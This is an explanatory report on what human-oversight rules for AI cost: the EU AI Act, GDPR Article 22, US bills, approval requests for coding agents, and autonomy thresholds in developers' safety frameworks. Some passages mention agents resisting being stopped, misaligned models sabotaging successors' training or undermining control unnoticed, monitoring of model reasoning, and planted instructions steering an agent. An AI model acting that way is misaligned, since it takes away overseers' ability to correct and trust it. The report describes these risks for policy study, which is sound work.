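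The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Providers can build the measures into the system, where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations and do not come from the Act.

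| What an overseer must be able to do | What a provider might supply |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice faults | Test results and a live display of what the system is doing |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine | Warnings, and practice cases with known answers |
| Interpret the output correctly | Explanations and confidence levels |
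| Decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to enter a different decision and undo the system's |
| Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state | A stop control and a routine for unfinished work |

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each output. A bank's overseer must be able to override a credit score, but the bank may use thousands of scores that no one has reviewed. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes five levels of autonomy. At the fourth, the agent pauses for a person's permission before any consequential action, and at the fifth, a person monitors the agent and can intervene. A provider can satisfy Article 14 at the fifth level, unless the risks are high enough that proportionate oversight requires closer supervision.

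A stop control has almost no effect on performance while nobody uses it. Making an agent stop in a safe state takes more work, because halting it while it is moving records between two databases could leave errors in both. The scaffold has to save the agent's progress or undo the unfinished changes.

Reversing an output can be harder still. Safin and Balta distinguish actions that are easy to undo, such as creating a draft or a pending record, from final submissions and payments. A provider could make an agent easier to oversee by letting it create only pending records, which a person then submits. The agent would do less of the job by itself, which is a deployment cost.

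The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a much broader stop control than Article 14 does. It would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if offered to others, earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. After a serious incident, the department could order a slowdown or shutdown. Such an order could affect every customer at once, while the stop control in Article 14 is for the people overseeing a particular deployment. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

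### When two people must check a match

Article 14 does require human approval for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can waive it for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities.

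If a system flags 200 matches a day and each check takes three minutes, two people checking every match separately will spend 200 × 2 × 3 = 1,200 minutes a day, or 20 hours. The rule may add only ten of those hours, because the deployer would probably have had someone check each match anyway, and the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the person operating the system to be one of the two. The staff time also depends on how many matches the system produces, because nobody has to check the passers-by it doesn't match. A system with fewer false matches would need fewer staff, which gives its developer a reason to train it better.

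### Who supplies the overseers

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed may create a serious enough risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

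The deployer may organise its own staff as long as it carries out the measures the provider specified, so providers have some control over their customers' wage bills. A good display and reliable warnings may let one person supervise many cases. If the provider's instructions instead say that "a trained employee should review each result", the deployer bears most of the cost. Customers will presumably consider this when they compare products.

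Police who search recordings for a particular suspect must also get authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding, either before the search or within 48 hours after it. They don't need authorisation when they are first identifying a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. Since police can search first and seek authorisation afterwards, the requirement need not slow an urgent investigation.

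### Why the duties start in 2027 and 2028

These duties don't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons were late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up the authorities needed to apply the rules. The preamble describes the compliance burden as heavier than expected but doesn't quantify it.

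Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption could delay improvements. If replacing the model inside a recruitment tool counts as a significant change, the provider would take on all the duties by installing a better model, and may keep the old one longer to stay exempt.

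### Laws that require a human decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and is stricter about automated decisions. Its Article 22, quoted in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the company must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

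The exceptions can greatly reduce the work that staff have to do. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 online applications a year. Someone has to decide all 10,000 if no exception applies, but if the contract exception applies and 3% of the refused applicants ask for a person, staff review 300.

A company can also stay outside Article 22 by having the AI advise a person who then decides, which is close to a use-restricted tool. This works only if the person really decides. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. The company that calculates the score may then have to comply with Article 22, as well as the bank that uses it.

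The future of Article 22 is unsettled. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban on fully automated decisions and says the European Commission wants to abandon that ban. The Commission proposed the change in a separate omnibus on data protection. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft compromise among member states dropped the proposed change. EACCNY, a transatlantic business group, noted in summer 2026 that the European Parliament had not yet taken a position and that the existing rules remained in force. According to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, the United Kingdom has already replaced its version of the article. The new British rules generally allow automated decisions with safeguards such as a right to human intervention, and keep tighter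 limits for sensitive data.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is narrower and leaves less room for exceptions. When a health insurer denies, delays or reduces care because it is not medically necessary, a licensed physician or other qualified health professional must make the decision, though an AI tool may help. Approvals don't require this, so an insurer can let software approve straightforward requests and send only the doubtful ones to a clinician. If an insurer would refuse 8% of 100,000 requests, clinicians must decide at least those 8,000.

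SB 1120 raised insurers' costs less than one might expect, because California already allowed only health professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary. The law stops insurers from saving money by automating these denials. It costs them little compared with today's staffing, but it might cost them a lot compared with having a capable AI do the work alone. People who object that such laws hurt competitiveness usually make the second comparison, and its result will change as models improve, even if the law stays the same.

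Other state rules require different amounts of human work. Since August 2025, Illinois has required a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan that AI produces for psychotherapy. California's privacy regulator requires less for significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Its rules, approved in 2025 with a compliance date of 1 January 2027, generally require a business that leaves such decisions to software to let people opt out or appeal to a human reviewer. A business avoids these duties if a person who understands the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision, so clicking "approve" on every recommendation would not be enough.

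| Rule | Must a person decide each case? | Who mainly pays | Does it restrict training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general oversight duty (from December 2027 or August 2028) | No, but someone must be able to intervene | Provider for the design, deployer for the staff | No |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification (from December 2027) | Yes, two people must confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions | Deployer | No |
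| GDPR Article 22 (in force) | Yes, unless an exception applies | Deployer, and sometimes the supplier of a score | No |
| SB 1120 (in force) | Yes, for denials, delays and reductions of care | Insurer | No |
| Illinois therapy law (in force) | Yes, for treatment plans | Therapist or clinic | No |
| California privacy rules (from January 2027) | No, if people can opt out or appeal | Deployer | No |

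None of these rules bans outcome-based reinforcement learning or any other training method. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output, but it refers to the interpretation methods available, so a provider need not replace a large neural network with a simpler, more interpretable model. The AI Act also sets standards for training data, but in a different article and for different reasons. A provider might have to add safety training so that an agent doesn't resist being stopped, but most measured performance losses from recent safety training methods are small.

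The rules also rarely affect companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic directly. They may apply when these companies deploy AI themselves, for instance in hiring, and they may reduce what other companies will pay for a model that can work alone. But medical and credit decisions are a small part of what a general model does, so the rules probably have little effect on what developers train for.

### A bill that could restrict training

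The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would instead apply oversight to the development of AI itself. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or the "inputs to the development of frontier models". CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as allowing it to ban fully automated AI research.

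These powers would affect developers in different ways. A limit on training inputs such as computing could leave the model less capable. A limit on the speed of progress would mainly cause delay. A rule that people must supervise AI systems doing research would restrict how a developer uses its existing models and slow work on the next one. How much performance developers would lose depends on the levels CAISI set, which the draft leaves open. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

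### Approval before release

Several American proposals would require the government to approve a model before release, which differs from requiring a person to approve the model's decisions. The government would review the model once, and if it passes, customers may be able to use it without human oversight. The review need not make the model less capable, so the main burden on developers is delay.

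The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous release. It would also require tests before a company used a model internally, which could delay the company's own research. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed going further by requiring AI companies to obtain federal charters. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her proposal as a framework rather than an introduced bill, and says high-risk systems would need federal approval before release.

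Some proposals limit how long a review can delay a release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model and allow a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to adopt the agency's recommendations before release, but could proceed if the government missed its deadline. If a company can work on its next model during the review, a 60-day wait delays each release by 60 days but does not make releases less frequent. The wait does not put a company behind rivals who face the same wait, though the company may fall behind foreign developers who sell elsewhere.

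A deadline limits the delay but weakens the safeguard. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about a similar plan, in which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI ran out of time, developers could release the model anyway, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on the agency's staffing. Under a licensing law without a deadline, however, a short-staffed regulator could delay a release indefinitely.

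Unpredictable delay may be worse for developers than a known wait. A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary government testing for up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. But the administration also forced Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In August, five Democratic senators complained that such "ad hoc and unpredictable" decisions hurt American competitiveness by encouraging customers to choose Chinese models (MeriTalk, *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). They asked for a review process set out in law, so they objected to the uncertainty rather than to review itself.

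### What the official cost estimates count

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost a provider about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Verifying compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission estimated that the time deployers spend on human oversight would cost them about €5,000 to €8,000 a year, depending on the use.

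The figure for deployers is a staff cost, and it only makes sense if people monitor the system without approving every decision. At an assumed €40 an hour, €8,000 pays for 200 hours a year, or less than an hour per working day. If each approval took five minutes, that would cover 2,400 decisions. A bank that had to approve 100,000 decisions would need about 8,300 hours, costing roughly €333,000. The Commission's estimate may be reasonable for Article 14's general duty, but it is of little use for estimating the cost of rules such as SB 1120.

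A supporting study, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, gave a higher estimate of €29,277 per system for five groups of requirements, including €7,764 for human oversight. The total is about 17% of the average system's value of €170,000. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, used the study to argue that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. Researchers at CEPS objected that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that did none of the required work already. Their objection seems right, since the Commission expected no more than 15% of AI applications to be high-risk.

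All these estimates predate ChatGPT, and none measures performance. They cover the cost of working hours, documents and tests, which Leike would call a development tax when the provider pays. They leave out the work a system could have done while it waited for a person, and any mistakes that overseers catch or introduce. Much of the burden that companies now describe is also paperwork. A practitioner writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists gaps at companies that use AI, including missing records of why a system is or isn't high-risk and missing documentation of human oversight.

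Article 14's effect on performance will depend heavily on what regulators accept as proof of compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A provider can satisfy a checklist by adding a stop button and writing a manual, which leaves the system's performance almost unchanged. An experiment might show that overseers miss most of the errors, and the provider might then have to slow the system down or send more of its decisions to people.

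## How much work is lost when a person must approve an agent's actions?

When a company requires a person to approve an agent's actions, the amount of work lost depends on how many actions need approval, how long the agent waits each time, and how often the reviewer changes the result.

The time lost depends on how many actions need approval. In a hypothetical job, an agent takes 60 actions of one minute each, so it needs 60 minutes if it works alone. If every action waits four minutes for approval, the job takes 60 + 60 × 4 = 300 minutes, five times as long. If only the three irreversible actions have to wait, it takes 60 + 3 × 4 = 72 minutes, a fifth longer than working alone.

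Most of those four minutes would probably pass before the person noticed the request, so a deployer can recover lost output by running several agents at once. Five agents that wait for every approval finish 60 actions an hour in total, as many as one agent that never waits. But the person must now answer 60 requests an hour, and if each takes a minute to judge, a sixth agent adds nothing. In *Beyond Code Generation*, a review of research on coding agents, Bhati (2026) notes that if people must read every line of code, the agents' useful output cannot exceed what those people can review. Running more agents also doesn't shorten any single job, which still takes five hours.

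How long an agent waits for approval also depends on the time of day. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about its customers, quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. By 5 a.m. it had produced three pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). If the agent had needed even a single approval at 10:05 p.m., it would probably have done nothing until morning.

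Approvals save time overall when reviewers catch enough mistakes. Suppose a mistake in the invented job takes two hours to repair. The three approvals add 12 minutes, so they save time on average if they prevent such a mistake in more than one job in ten. Approving all 60 actions adds four hours, so it saves time only if it prevents more than two such mistakes per job on average.

### How many actions are worth reviewing?

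Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, express this trade-off as a formula. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β a measure of how errors spread among unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

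The first term is the work lost to reviews, and the second is the harm from unreviewed actions. An agent can repeat an error many times before anyone checks. In an example from the book, misleading text on a supplier's web page leads a purchasing agent to ignore a rival supplier and place forty overpriced orders before the monthly review.

T(a) is lowest where its slope, −c + h + 2βha, equals zero. Solving for a gives

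a* = (c − h)/(2βh).

If the result is below 0, reviewing everything has the lowest cost, and if it is above 1, reviewing nothing does. In the table, β is 1.5 and all costs are in units of c.

| h/c | Best share unreviewed (a*) | Cost with everything reviewed | Cost at a* | Cost with nothing reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 2.00 |
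| 1.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

(Darapaneni and colleagues describe the ratio behind 0.78 as "a third", but exactly one third would give 0.67.)

When h/c is 0.3, reviewing everything costs 37% more than the best mix, while reviewing nothing costs only 3% more. When h/c is 0.8, reviewing everything costs about 1% more than the best mix, while reviewing nothing costs roughly twice as much. Requiring approval of every action thus adds substantial cost for low-stakes work but almost none for riskier work. A law that requires a human decision sets a to 0 in both cases.

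The model is theoretical, and Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated its parameters. It also treats all actions alike, although in practice a few usually carry most of the risk, so which actions people review may matter more than how many. Safin and Balta distinguish two ways to choose them. A checkpoint always pauses the agent before a particular step, whatever it has produced. With escalation, the agent stops and asks a person when it is unsure or the case falls outside its remit. Escalation wastes less time on routine cases, but it works only if the agent recognises when it needs help.

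A further assumption in the model is that reviewers catch every harmful action, and there is good evidence that they don't.

### What people do with approval requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before writing to any file or running any command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users could not start a large task and walk away.

Many users turned approval requests off. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that in Anthropic's early 2026 study of how people use its agents, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by about their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work an agent does between two messages from the user) compared with 5% for new users, according to a copy of the study in The Greek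 Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users seem to have stopped approving actions in advance and started stepping in when something looked wrong.

*Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (gu-log, 2026) reports that interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Better models could explain both changes, so these figures don't show that intervening less made the agents more successful.

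Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Since most commands are harmless, a careful reviewer might also approve nearly all of them, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed an obviously dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured.

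The testers rejected the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated guardrail blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the guardrail missed, so using both would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

Anthropic sells the product this result favours, and testers on a practice project had less to lose than engineers working on their own systems. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a blog post that shares Anthropic's title, the programmer Simon Willison agrees that people tire of confirming actions. But he points out that the guardrail still misses 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent evidence that it can resist malicious instructions planted in what the agent reads.

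A review is worth much less when reviewers miss most dangerous commands. In the simplest version of the cost model, where errors don't spread (β = 0) and reviewers catch everything, a review is worthwhile if the harm h is greater than the cost of the review c. If reviewers prevent only a share d of the harm, h must be greater than c/d. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the harm must be more than seven times the cost of a review, and at 5% it must be more than twenty times. Requiring more approvals adds to the total wait and tires reviewers, which makes each approval less useful.

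People object much more often when they review something larger than a single command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans. Bhati cites a Stanford dataset of 6,000 real coding sessions in which users corrected, interrupted or otherwise pushed back against the agent in 44% of turns. These percentages measure different things, and an objection isn't always an improvement. Still, they suggest that reviewing one plan can change more than reviewing dozens of commands, and the agent has to wait only once.

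### What happened when approvals became rarer

In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review by this guardrail the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. When the guardrail blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Vorwerck reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

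Anthropic reports that, among business customers who adopted automatic review, users submit about 25% more pull requests. The figure comes from comparing groups, not from an experiment, so the adopters may have been keener users to begin with. But it may understate the work lost under a strict approval rule, because many people were already avoiding some or all approvals. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and half of active users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval.

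Even so, 25% is far less than the fivefold difference in the invented example. One likely reason is that people still review the finished code. Bhati describes a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, which estimated that autonomous agents increased the number of code changes by 180% but software releases by only 30%. If human review at the end of a project limits how fast software is released, removing approvals earlier mostly leaves more code waiting for review.

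The best-known randomised experiments on output and time compare work with AI to work without it. Bhati summarises three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which AI assistance raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. In a smaller trial in early 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to speed them up. Neither result shows how much time closer supervision adds, but the second is a reason to distrust people's impressions of how much time they lose to approvals.

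Companies that cut back on approvals have tended to keep them where mistakes would be serious. Before automatic review was available, the Nuro engineer built a similar tool that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. At that rate, six of the 60 actions in the invented example would wait for approval, and the job would take 84 minutes. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, keeps a person in charge of messages to other people. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto still checks each step by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure.

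### Does approval cost more as agents work longer alone?

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. The uncertainty is large, with a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR has since added Claude Mythos Preview, but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

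A longer job doesn't by itself lose a larger proportion of its time to approvals. If every one-minute action waits four minutes for approval, a job takes five times as long whether it has 60 actions or 600. But newer agents can do more without approvals. Someone using GPT-4 as an agent had to check it every few minutes anyway, so a rule requiring those checks would have slowed them down very little. The same rule prevents a newer agent from finishing a day's work by itself.

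METR says that agents, when they succeed, typically complete tasks several times faster than people do. Suppose a job takes a person 12 hours, and an agent can do it in three through 180 one-minute actions. If each action waits four minutes for approval, the agent takes 15 hours, three more than the person would have taken alone.

As Gwern argued, waiting for a person matters more as the AI gets faster. If the agent in the first example needed only six seconds per action, the job would take 6 minutes without approvals, 18 minutes with three approvals, and 246 minutes, or 41 times as long, if a person had to approve all sixty actions.

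The horizons probably overstate how long companies can leave agents alone. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, and agents do worse on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam compares horizons at a stricter 80% success rate. The horizon is about 4 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks, but only about 16 minutes for agents doing real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and they work more slowly than employees who know it well. The OpenAI figure also depends on Naam's own adjustments for unclear tasks and faulty tools.

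Long unattended runs were rare when Anthropic studied Claude Code. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, the median turn lasted 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. A rule requiring agents to check in every hour would have affected very few turns then, but it would affect more now that people leave agents running overnight.

### When a person makes the agent better

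OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of real research tasks the company's agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. More than half of the longer tasks that succeeded needed at least one human intervention in the six months before OpenAI's September report, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

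In a 2025 Microsoft study that Bhati describes, 19 developers worked with an agent on 33 real software problems. The developers were more successful when they worked through a problem with the agent in stages than when they handed over the whole problem at once.

A short review can save far more time than it takes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent needs three hours per attempt, succeeds half the time, and starts again after each failure. It then takes six hours on average to succeed. If a ten-minute review of its plan before each attempt raises the success rate to 75%, the average falls to 190/0.75 = 253 minutes, which saves 107 minutes even after counting the time spent on review.

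This calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which favors the unsupervised agent. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. If an agent always fails at a task, a person's correction may be the only thing that helps.

Even when reviewing plans benefits a deployer, a rule requiring approval may not, because the deployer can review plans without one. The rule helps only if deployers would otherwise skip worthwhile reviews. They may do so out of impatience, or because someone else bears the harm. In the purchasing example, the rival supplier loses forty orders but had no say in how closely anyone supervised the agent. A company that counts only its own losses will set h too low and review too little. Mandatory approval then still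 reduces the company's performance, even if it leaves people better off overall.

### Which objections assume approval of every step?

Required approvals impose a deployment cost, since going from manual approval to automatic review in Claude Code takes only a change of settings.

Anthropic argues in its study that rules "requiring humans to approve every action" create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The evidence supports this objection. Such rules can make a job take several times longer, and people who face dozens of approval requests stop noticing the dangerous ones.

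Objections to "a human in the loop" are much weaker against a rule that a person must approve the plan, confirm payments and deletions, or be able to stop the agent. The EU's AI Act generally requires something closer to this than to approval of every step. Critics assume approval of every step when they multiply the delay by the number of actions, or argue that reviewers will click "approve" without reading. Three requests in an hour add little delay and give the reviewer less reason to stop paying attention.

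The objection that agents could no longer work overnight is stronger, because one request made when no one is available to approve it is enough to stop the work. Even then, a deployer can often have the agent set aside the actions that need approval and continue with the rest until someone arrives in the morning.

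## What do autonomy thresholds in developers' safety frameworks cost?

An autonomy threshold places little burden on a developer until one of its models reaches a certain level of ability, but the burden may then be large. By contrast, requiring people to approve an agent's actions burdens a company from the day it starts using the agent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written autonomy thresholds into their safety frameworks, which are published documents that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company would do about them.

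In a post about its own framework, Anthropic (2026) describes these promises as "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeds a certain capability level, the company introduces stricter safeguards. The frameworks also have thresholds for capabilities other than autonomy, such as helping with biological or chemical weapons.

### Testing below the threshold, safeguards above it

While its models remain below a threshold, a developer's main burden is testing how close they are to it. Anthropic (2026) reports in its framework's change log that it finished one round of tests three days late. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush.

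Testing gets harder near a threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies end. A developer who can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can delay it for more tests or, as Anthropic has done, assume that it has crossed and pay for the safeguards.

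When a model crosses an autonomy threshold, a framework may call for better security against theft of the model's weights, safeguards against misuse, a written argument that the model is safe, limits on how the company's own staff use it, or a halt to development. The cost depends on which of these applies and how firmly the company has committed to it.

### The thresholds for AI research

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two autonomy thresholds. One covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. A model reaches this threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive systems, and it is independent and deceptive enough that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that later has catastrophic results. Anthropic expects models to reach the threshold first inside AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their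 successors.

The other threshold in Anthropic's policy, Automated R&D, has two alternative tests. Anthropic's models would meet the first if they could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. They would meet the second if AI progress became twice as fast, plausibly because of automated research, and seemed likely to keep accelerating. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if computing and algorithms normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

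Anthropic may be fairly close to meeting the second test. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that METR examined the company's internal data in autumn 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier, and thought much of the increase came from AI assistance. This doesn't establish that the threshold has been met, because the threshold covers AI capabilities in general and compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely keep overall progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, so a company could depend on AI for most of its progress without meeting it.

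OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3 in four weeks.

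The High level requires stronger security. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It treats the ability to act for a long time without direction separately, as a research category. If a model has that ability and reaches the High or Critical level in another area, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment.

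The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) also has two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the lower one when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the higher one when it could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. DeepMind recommends tighter security at both, and reviews a safety argument before releasing such a model or using it internally at scale. Other thresholds cover a model's ability to undermine human control unnoticed. For these, DeepMind proposes automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning.

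### Which consequences bind

All three frameworks are voluntary. California's SB 53 and some other laws now require developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, but Anthropic addresses those laws in a separate document, as does OpenAI (2026). The table therefore shows how firmly the companies have committed themselves, but not what a court would enforce.

| Consequence | Main cost | How firmly it binds |
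|---|---|---|
| Testing | Money, sometimes delay | Firmly, though the companies design the tests |
| Stronger security | Money, and delay if training has to wait for it | Firmly at OpenAI's High level; Anthropic only recommends the strictest standard to the industry |
| Public risk reports | Money | Anthropic must publish them, but need not show that the risk is low |
| Safety argument before internal use | Delay | DeepMind plans one for large-scale use |
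| Limits on how staff use a model | Deployment cost | Anthropic recommends them to the industry at its research threshold |
| Delay to development and release | Delay | Anthropic promises it in two situations, both of which depend on rivals |
| Halt to development | Delay | OpenAI promises it at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards |

None of these consequences rules out a training method. If a developer halts a run and later resumes it as planned, it loses time, but the finished model is as capable as it would have been without the halt. A halt would make the model less capable only if the developer had to give up a training method to resume.

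The companies also decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for a "superhuman" research scientist and doesn't define the safeguards that would end a halt. Outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, but none tested it for self-improvement. A developer that interprets the threshold and decides when the safeguards are adequate has a lot of control over how long a halt lasts.

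OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice.

### How Anthropic replaced its promise to halt

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. Under this earlier, simpler commitment, Anthropic would have had to wait if the measures weren't ready, whatever its rivals were doing.

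In March 2025 Anthropic divided its AI research threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities. If a model reached the lower level, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them.

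On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, so it was already doing much of what the threshold would have required. Anthropic rewrote the whole framework two weeks later.

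Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, 2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would become less able to do safety research.

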